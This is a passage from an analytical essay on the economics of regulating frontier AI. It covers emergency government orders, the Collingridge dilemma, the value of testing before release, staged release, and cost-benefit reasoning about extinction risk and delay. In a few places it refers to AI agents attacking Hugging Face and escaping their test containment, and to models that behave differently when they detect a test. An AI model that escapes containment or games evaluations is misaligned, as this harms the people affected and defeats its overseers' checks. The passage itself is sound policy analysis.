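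"National security" is as open-ended a phrase as "the public interest", and in June the government invoked it without most of what had kept the agencies in Short's study predictable. The government did not publish the order or explain why it had singled out one developer, and no court reviewed its reasons before the controls ended. Some people suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Without a published standard, neither the government nor its critics could settle the question. The Cato Institute called the shortage of known facts troubling for the rule of law, and Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

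Supporters of such powers can fairly reply that officials cannot wait months for a hearing before acting on a serious flaw. An emergency order could still expire after a fixed period unless officials gave their reasons to a court, in private if necessary. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department may have few options besides private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Undersecretary Kessler, whose agency administers export controls, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" (S&P Global).

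The outcome resembled regulation but was not binding. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests, and it promised the government earlier access to its most capable models. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, and both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. The paper cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. National security can justify stopping a sale when market failure alone would not, but developers cannot tell which precautions would prevent another order if they do not know what triggered the last one.

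## Deciding before the harms are known

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, when few people could have known how dangerous the model was. Governments often have to act on new technology with this little information, and waiting for more has disadvantages too. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, businesses and households have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

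The early history of AI law shows how poor foresight can be. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, from early 2021, was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Policymakers were then worried mainly about discrimination and surveillance, and ChatGPT did not appear until the following year.

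Nuclear power is the standard example of the other half of the dilemma. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the American Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not think they were the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis blame regulators for fixing the rules too early. The economist Joshua Gans puts more weight on the earlier choice of light water reactors for submarines, which drew private companies to the same design (Gans, 2024, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*). On either account, an early decision closed off safer options before anyone had compared them properly.

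Not every technology becomes so entrenched. Gans notes that governments replaced leaded petrol and the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. How hard a frontier model is to withdraw depends partly on how its developer supplies it. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 for everyone because customers use the model over the internet and never hold a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Dependence can also make withdrawal difficult even when it is technically easy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up tools like ChatGPT even if the tools prove to harm learning.

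### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. The moderate form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A more demanding form requires the developer to prove safety. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 took this position, saying that powerful AI systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will ..." and the risks manageable.

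The best argument for precaution is that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. If a government delays a system that turns out to be safe, people lose some months of its benefits and then get the rest. If it allows a harmful system that nobody can withdraw, the damage continues. Regulators who wait for proof of harm may also act only after a disaster.

Sunstein has objected in other work that the demanding form of the precautionary principle forbids every choice, since delay carries risks too. For example, patients may die waiting for a drug that a better model would have found. This is a strong objection to assuming that caution carries no risk, but it has less force against the moderate form, which asks for cost-effective measures and is mainly concerned with irreversible damage.

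Supporters of permissionless innovation put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer, who popularised the name in a 2014 book, argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. The strongest argument for this view is that officials cannot list a technology's harms or benefits in advance. People discover both, along with many of the remedies, by using it. The damage from a mistaken ban is also hard to see, because nobody can point to the inventions it prevented.

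Bryan and Teodoridis come close to this position, though they accept that markets left alone distort innovation. They cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with users' intentions. If so, a limit on model size could block a solution to the problem it was meant to contain. They would restrict developers in advance only for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms" and otherwise rely more on liability.

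Experience since 2023 gives this side some support. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge in hindsight that the pause letter was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though the known damage from that attack was modest. But a few years without major harm are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

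### What a test is worth

Precaution and permissionless innovation are both rules for deciding what to do when people do not know whether a system is harmful. Sometimes they can find out first. Suppose society gains 10 from releasing a system if it is harmless and loses 30 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 20%. A test that costs 1 shows whether the system is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
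|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Test, then release only if harmless | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Release now, and withdraw after losing 5 | 10 | −5 | 7 |

Testing is better than releasing at once, which is better than a ban. The 5 units gained by testing instead of releasing now are what economists call the value of an option, here the option not to release. The same reasoning applies to any costly decision that is hard to reverse. A company that builds its business around today's AI cannot easily switch when better AI arrives, so *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares committing at once with waiting or paying for a small trial. A trial is worth its cost only if it leaves the company better placed when it decides.

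If a harmful system can be withdrawn after doing only 5 units of damage, testing and immediate release tie at 7. In general, let p be the chance of harm, R the loss before anyone can withdraw the system and c the cost of the test. Testing first is better than releasing at once when

pR > c

Without withdrawal, pR is 0.2 × 30, or 6, which exceeds the test's cost of 1. With withdrawal, it is 0.2 × 5, or 1, equal to the test's cost. If officials could act faster and limit the loss to 3, immediate release would be better by 0.4. The dispute over precaution is therefore partly about R, the size of the loss. People who think of AI as software that a company can patch overnight will favour release, while those who think of published weights or a stolen database will favour the test.

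Testing can be better than a ban even when the chance of harm is high. If that chance were 50%, then on average releasing the system now would lose 10, a ban would gain nothing, and a test would gain 4.

### A developer who sees less danger

So far one decision-maker has weighed everything. Now suppose the developer decides, receives the whole gain and must by law pay for the whole loss. It differs from the regulator only in thinking the chance of harm is 2%.

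| Choice | Value if the chance of harm is 2% | Value if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.8 − 0.6 = 9.2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Test first | 9.8 − 1 = 8.8 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

The developer releases without testing, and if the regulator is right, this costs society 5. Liability and a tax on harm both determine what the developer would pay after a disaster, but they don't change how likely it thinks a disaster is. It will buy the test only if it puts the chance above one in thirty. Raising the penalty from 30 to more than 50 would persuade this developer to test, but one that put the chance at 0.2% would need a penalty above 500. A regulator who doesn't know what developers believe can't tell how large the penalty needs to be.

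This disagreement is central to the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, which has one developer and two periods. The developer can sell its system to some or all of the population in the first period and decide again in the second. Wider use in the first period raises the chance of learning how harmful the system is. In the model, developers are never more pessimistic than society, their beliefs are private, and arguing with them does not change their minds. The first release can be reversed, and a test has no fixed cost. Under these conditions, a tax on realised harm works if everyone shares the same beliefs but fails if developers are more optimistic than society, as in the example.

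A tax that the developer pays in advance, equal to the harm the regulator expects, does better but still fails, because the developer also chooses the size of the test. In a simplified version of the model, the regulator wants the number of test users, m, that maximises

√(m/κ) × V − Cm

Here C is the expected net harm from each test user, V is the value of learning whether to release the system to everyone, and κ is the number of test users needed to be certain of learning the answer. Suppose C is $100, V is $100m and κ is one million. The best test has 250,000 users. It has a 50% chance of giving an answer, so its expected benefit is $50m, and its expected harm is $25m.

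An optimistic developer, taxed $100 for each user, faces the right cost but overrates the benefit, because it thinks the test is very likely to end in approval. If it puts V at $200m, it will choose a test of one million users. By the regulator's estimate, that test does $100m of harm and produces an answer worth $100m, so there is no net gain. The regulator could correct the tax for the developer's optimism if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But the corrected tax is higher for optimists, so developers would pretend to be worried.

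Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule in two stages. If the expected harm is small, the regulator lets the developer release the system to everybody. Otherwise, it limits the first release, in this example to 250,000 users. Every developer wants a test at least that large, so each runs a test of that size, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The rule also works when a developer could not pay for the harm, because it does not depend on payment.

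The case for the rule depends on whose beliefs are used to measure welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's, so the developer is mistaken by assumption, though its engineers may know the system better than any official. In the example, requiring a test leaves society 0.4 worse off if the developer is right about the 2%, and 5 better off if the regulator is right about the 20%. The requirement is therefore worthwhile if the regulator has more than about a 7% chance of being right, which is a low bar because the test is cheap. If the test cost 5, the chance would have to be more than 80%.

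Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* is more favourable to liability. It finds that liability does better than prior restrictions in many cases, because companies take possible harm into account when they choose which technology to develop. But the paper assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger. A regulator who agrees with a developer about the risk, and only wants it to take harm to others into account, can rely more on liability. If the developer sincerely sees no danger, liability will do little to change its behaviour until after an accident.

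### Learning with time or through use

A regulator who cannot get a quick test might still wait for evidence. Whether waiting helps depends on where the evidence comes from, and economists have given opposite advice on the pace of AI because they make different assumptions about that source.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may end in disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming, so the safest sectors should adopt first and the rest should follow, slowly and then faster. If new and old technology do a job equally well at the start, a sector should switch once

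Q_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the extra output available now. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would strike in that case, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket contains the losses after the disaster, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates with the old and the new technology. If η is zero, so is the right side, and nothing justifies delay. As in the example with the test, the case for delay depends on irreversibility.

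Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster, a 50% chance that a sector is stuck with the new technology, and damage of one to five times output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth about $71 today if it grows at 2.6% and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. At 5%, it is worth $42 and $83. Because the results depend so much on the discount rate, the adoption times in this example are not a forecast.

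The slow pace also reflects how little people learn each year. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if it is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. One year without a disaster therefore lowers the estimated probability that one is coming only from 20% to 19.2%, and 20 such years lower it to 8.4%. People learn at this rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

Gans drops that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024). In this model, if a system is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of the economy that uses it. If half the economy uses the system and nothing goes wrong, an initial 20% probability that it is harmful falls to about 11%. If nobody uses it, the probability stays at 20% no matter how long everyone waits. Gans then compares the best pace of adoption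 with and without this learning.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| With time, or in a laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even without learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not. The pessimist may speed up adoption because a small release, even an irreversible one, can be worth making for information that might justify a larger release later.

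In the earlier example, the value of waiting depends heavily on the source of learning. Suppose there is no test, a release cannot be withdrawn, and a year's delay lowers the value of the outcome by 1. If the regulator will learn the truth within the year whether or not anyone uses the system, waiting is worth 7, the same as the test. If the regulator can learn it only through use, it knows no more after the year, so waiting is worth 1, compared with 2 for releasing immediately.

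Neither assumption fits every harm feared from frontier AI. Experts can test before release whether a model can write working attack code, and a month of careful testing may teach them more than a year of ordinary use. Gans accepts that laboratories can find such direct effects, but expects them to miss what happens when people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work hard to assess, or it might give each of them a patient tutor, and no laboratory can show which effect will be larger across a school system. The argument for delay is therefore much stronger for dangerous abilities than for social effects. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves mention that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

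Waiting also adds no knowledge of dangerous abilities unless somebody uses the time to study them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers whether a developer should pause for safety research before or after its models become more capable. Postponing the research can be worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the developer has less protection in the meantime, and pausing with a more capable model may itself be more dangerous.

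### Speed limits and staged release

A regulator who is unsure whether evidence will come from expanding the technology or from waiting can try to learn from both. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn as the technology grows and as time passes, and the growth cannot be undone. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator sets a maximum scale at each date based on what it knows by then. The developer may do as it likes below that maximum without paying anything.

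Under this limit, the worst possible outcome is at least as good as under any other rule the regulator could choose, whatever the developer has privately learned. This holds even if the developer cares less about harm than society does or gains more from success, as long as it knows at least as much as the regulator. A developer that goes slower than the limit allows probably has bad news or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits in either case. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the limit later, so developers cannot profit by rushing ahead and expecting it to give way. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that the boundaries of a trial should move only when the regulator's own estimate of the danger changes.

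They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. These are large gaps, since their model assumes a scale that officials can measure. The number of users is easy to count but is of little use for an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

Developers already use a voluntary version of the same idea, staged release, in which a few people get access first and others later. During 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four versions of increasing size, and released the full version after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, people often found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about its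 risks.

Staged release can do some good even if nobody learns anything about the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software weaknesses. An attacker has to find a weakness and write code to exploit it, while a defender has to find it, write, test and release a patch, and wait for users to install it. Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender and can make things worse. Giving it to the defender first provides a temporary head start. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model.

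The evidence for this result is weaker than the Firefox example suggests, because Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of how much AI speeds up each step from a panel of language models, not from recorded attacks. Defenders also benefit only while attackers lack a comparable model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-weight models and finds that giving defenders a period of access works best when misuse would be heavy, while releasing the weights immediately with safeguards works better when it would be moderate. The selected defenders can represent everyone else only if they resemble the people at risk. A group of large technology companies may protect browsers and operating systems well but leave out small hospitals that run their own old software.

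### Harms that a limited test would miss

The two-stage rule depends on its test, and a small test is unlikely to reveal a rare harm. If a system causes a serious accident for one user in a million, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of showing it. A trial would need about three million users for a 95% chance. After release to 100 million people, there would be about 100 accidents. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this, since in their model it may be certain whether a system is harmful only when the whole population uses it, and the test is then no longer limited.

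Searching for a fault works better than waiting for it to appear. Developers hire experts to attack their models (red-teaming). An expert who tries a thousand ways round a safeguard may find a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. Red-teaming suits misuse better than accidents, because criminals also search for faults. It is less reliable for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

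Delayed harms are harder to deal with, because adding users does not make them appear sooner. The painkiller Vioxx passed its clinical trials and went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in people who took it for more than 18 months. Emotional dependence on a chatbot or loss of skills could take at least as long to show. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, early effects differ from lasting ones by a random amount that averages zero, so a trial is as likely to exaggerate the danger as to understate it. For harms that build up with use, a short trial will nearly always understate the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit suits these harms better, because it keeps some restraint until enough time has passed.

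An unreliable test can still be worth having, depending on what would happen without it. Suppose the test in the first example catches a harmful system only half the time. Testing is then worth 4, compared with 2 for releasing at once, and it would be worth its cost even if it caught only one harmful system in five. But if the chance of harm is 50%, the regulator would otherwise keep the system off the market, and releasing every system that passes the same test leads to a loss of 3.5. The test would have to catch about three harmful systems in four to be worth using. Weak tests are therefore better than letting developers release systems without permission, but it is dangerous to lift a well-founded restriction because of them.

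A test can also cause the harm it is meant to detect, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose that a harmful system has an even chance of escaping from the test and doing the full 30 of damage. The added expected damage of 3 reduces the value of a perfect test from 7 to 4, which is still more than the 2 from releasing the system untested. But the developer would now gain more by isolating the test properly than by making it more accurate.

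## Weighing the benefits of a rule against its costs

The testing examples assumed that a harmful system would cause a loss of 30 units. A government that must show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, as American agencies do, has to estimate such losses in money. If people might die, officials also need a way to compare deaths with the cost of preventing them.

### The value of a statistical life

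American agencies count each death that a rule prevents as a benefit of about $10m. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life and base it on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In an example from the newsletter Platypus Economics, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10m, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure is not the price of any particular person's life, since that person might give up everything they own to survive.

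Airbags cost Americans about $6bn a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, or $1.2m per death prevented. If preventing a death is worth $10m, the benefit is $50bn a year, so the rule requiring airbags easily passes. A rule that cost $50m per death prevented would fail, because the people it protected would rather keep the money. The $10m figure measures willingness to pay, so it depends on income. European estimates are about half the American ones, and a calculation that used each country's own figure would count a death in a poor country as a smaller loss.

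### Jones's calculation for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from a 1% risk and values a life at $10m, so removing the risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, that sum is at least 5% of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's total output) each year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

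But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which may be impossible. Jones therefore models a person who divides income between consumption and safety, where the risk δ falls as spending on safety, x, rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. Jones chose a main case, then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from a range.

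| Assumption | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is half as large. Across the simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is justified in 65% of them, and spending nothing is best in 33%, where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310bn a year, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones.

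None of these results gives weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one would raise the main case to 29.5%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot rely on the interests of distant generations, because doing so would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

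But the percentages look too high even on Jones's assumptions. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of GDP per head for ten years, a total of about $134,000, to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10m a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one year's. Jones notes in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP in the main case cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.75%, which amounts to paying $85,000 for a benefit of $25,000.

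With all ten years counted, even the first dollar spent in the main case prevents only about 40 cents of expected loss, so the best amount to spend would be zero. If the risk were 5%, the median answer to one question in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the first dollar would prevent about $2. The specific percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the reasoning behind them is sounder, since even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. How much to spend depends mostly on what the money would achieve, which nobody has measured.

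According to Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, but wrote this paper and the growth paper discussed below before the move.

### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Jones's method treats the extinction of 340 million Americans as 340 million separate deaths. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, compares this with what Americans spend on defence against asteroids. On a generous estimate, the programme has cost $3bn. Chevalier guesses that it halved the danger, reducing the chance that an asteroid wipes out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. That prevents about 4,100 deaths on average, at roughly $0.75m each. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5m, which allows for people having fewer years left when the danger arrives.

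It is more likely that voters and politicians handle tiny probabilities badly than that people mind extinction less than the same number of separate deaths, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA. Either way, past spending is weak evidence of what a government should spend. Chevalier's comparison is more useful for predicting what governments will do, especially when other countries can benefit from the protection without paying for it.

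The economist Danial Lashkari argues in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that spending on AI safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down, because most safety proposals would also affect how fast it develops. A government that slowed AI would also have to count the benefits that would be lost or delayed.

### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs those benefits against the risk of extinction. Suppose that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

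δv ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American v is about 6, so the cost is 6% against a gain of 10%. As people get richer, v rises, because life becomes more valuable relative to another purchase. They should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. If γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, they should accept a chance of about 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead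 of 1%, they should never start, because the cost of 12% would exceed the gain of 10%.

In another version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited income at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
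| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited income hardly changes the answer, because money can raise well-being only up to a ceiling. Longer life can change it much more. If AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200, so a person who took a 25% chance of dying immediately could still expect 150 years. Jones discounts later years, which changes the exact figures but not the pattern.

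Economists disagree about γ. Lashkari cites studies of how the value of life rises with income, which imply that γ is between about 0.3 and 0.8. At such values people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited income. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that macroeconomists mostly use values of 1 or more. The studies measure choices about small risks, so they may be a poor guide to a gamble with everyone's life. Jones cautions in Stanford GSB's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024) that none of the results are predictive or prescriptive. An agency could hardly base a rule on a calculation whose answer ranges from 2% to 35% depending on γ.

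### The break-even test

Officials who cannot estimate a rule's benefits can instead work out how large they would have to be to cover its cost. This is a break-even test, which OMB's 2003 guidance recommends for benefits that agencies cannot put into figures. If a rule costs C a year, N is the population and L is the value of a statistical life, the rule breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of everyone's death by

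C/(N × L)

For the United States, N × L is 340 million times $10m, or $3,400 trillion. A rule that costs $3.4bn a year therefore pays for itself if it cuts the yearly risk by one in a million. The same rule would have to cut the risk by much more if the worst outcome were the $1,000bn disaster used in earlier examples.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Cut needed in the yearly chance that all Americans die | Cut needed in the yearly chance of a $1,000bn disaster |
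|---|---|---|
| $34m | 1 in 100 million | 0.0034 percentage points |
| $3.4bn | 1 in a million | 0.34 percentage points |
| $100bn | 1 in 34,000 | 10 percentage points |

The last row uses $100bn a year, which Jones calls straightforward to justify. To be worth the money, ten years of that spending would have to cut the risk of extinction from, say, 1% to 0.97%.

A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is so small that supporters of almost any rule could claim to achieve it. A law requiring developers to publish their models' weights, so that defenders could study them, would pass a cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by that much. So would a law banning publication, though the two laws cannot both reduce the risk. Nobody could observe a change that small, so experience would not show which law had worked.

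A rule could also raise the risk, for instance by moving development to a country with weaker safeguards. Suppose a rule costs $3.4bn and cutting the risk by one in a million is worth the same amount. If there is a 60% chance that the rule cuts the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by as much, the expected benefit is only $0.68bn, a fifth of the cost. If the rule were more likely to raise the risk than to lower it, it would not be worth adopting even if it were free.

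The test is more useful when advocates of a rule divide the risk reduction they claim into steps that others can check. Suppose that agents escaping from developers' tests create a yearly one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, and that half of this risk comes from developers the rule would cover. Suppose also that the isolation the rule requires would prevent a tenth of a covered developer's risk, and that developers responsible for 40% of the covered risk would not otherwise have used it. The rule then cuts the yearly risk by two in a million, which is worth $6.8bn and justifies a cost of $3.4bn. If developers responsible for only 10% of the covered risk would not otherwise have used isolation, the benefit is $1.7bn and the rule fails the test. The one-in-10,000 figure is still a guess, but engineers can test whether the isolation works, and inspectors can find out who already uses it.

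### What compliance costs

Official estimates of the cost of AI rules are fairly small, but they leave out a lot. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The EU added the Act's duties on general-purpose models later, so these figures do not cover frontier developers.

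In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies training the largest models should regularly report their plans, security measures and safety test results. It estimated that this would take the companies 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, the rule would cost $1m a year and break even if it cut the yearly risk of extinction by one in 3.4 billion. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. Reporting costs little because developers already have the information, but it reduces risk only if somebody acts on the reports.

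Costs, like benefits, count only if the rule adds them, so a law that makes a developer spend $120m on tests instead of $100m costs $20m. A fine or a tax on harm is not a cost to society, because the government receives what the developer pays. The precautions developers take to avoid paying are a cost. Society also loses when the rule leads developers to abandon useful products or release them late, though no company records that loss in its accounts.

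### Innovation that does not happen

Medical implants provide some of the best evidence on how legal risk affects innovation. Around 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt amid lawsuits over its products, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Large chemical companies earned very little from implants, and several stopped supplying the firms that made them. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022) found that this increase in liability risk reduced implant patenting by about 35%. It had no significant effect on polymer patenting, so the harm to innovation fell on the suppliers' customers.

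Like the polymer makers, frontier developers supply many other businesses, which build products on their models. A developer that earned little from hospitals might refuse to serve them if the rules on medical uses were strict. Its own research would continue as before, so an official who looked only at the developer would miss the loss to hospitals.

The parallel is limited because DuPont faced open-ended lawsuits, whereas a rule can tell a company in advance what it has to do. In 1998, Congress reduced the suppliers' fears with a law that protected them from most such suits. Legal risk also keeps some dangerous products from being made. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits over medical devices reduced the number of new devices but did not slow patenting, and seemed to lead companies to make safer devices.

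Officials should value lives lost because of a rule the same as lives it saves. Suppose a rule with compliance costs of $3.4bn a year also blocks a medical product that would have prevented 1,000 deaths a year. Those deaths add $10bn a year to the cost, so the cut in risk needed to break even rises from one in a million to about four in a million.

### The cost of delay

A delay can cost far more than compliance if AI would bring large medical gains. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so that they could expect 1,400 years. If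 x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but most rules would only postpone a launch. When Bostrom allows the risk to fall as safety research continues, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years. Under many assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the finished system. This advice assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it, but OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July 2026.

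Jones argues for large spending on safety and Bostrom argues against long delays, though both leave out future generations. Their positions are compatible because delay, unlike spending, postpones any life-saving benefits of AI. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a rule that delayed this by a year would lead to about 6.2 million more deaths. Counting lives alone, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance that everyone dies by about 0.08 percentage points, 800 times the reduction that justifies a $3.4bn rule. A one-month delay would need a reduction of less than 0.007 points.

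These thresholds would be lower if officials counted years of life rather than lives, because most people who die waiting for a treatment are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young. Delaying a model by a month may also delay treatments by less than a month. If researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test on patients, the delay causes few extra deaths.

The people who lose most from delay differ from those who lose most from a disaster. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick have the strongest interest in an early launch, since they may not live to see a later one, while healthy young people can wait for safer systems. Jones similarly argues that poor people gain more from growth and would reasonably accept more risk for it. The governments of rich countries, which will write most of the rules on frontier AI, may therefore be more cautious than people in poor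 countries would want.

Testing before release causes less delay than a fixed pause. Suppose one system in five fails its test and needs six more months of work. A rule that held back only those systems would delay the average launch by 1.2 months, plus the time for the test. A compulsory six-month pause would delay every launch by six months, including the four in five that were ready.

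## When regulation fails or serves the industry

A break-even calculation assumes that a rule will work as intended. But companies lobby the legislators who write the rule, and officials apply it with limited time and information. The result may be government failure, in which an intervention meant to correct a market leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. One cause is regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public.

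### Why small groups win

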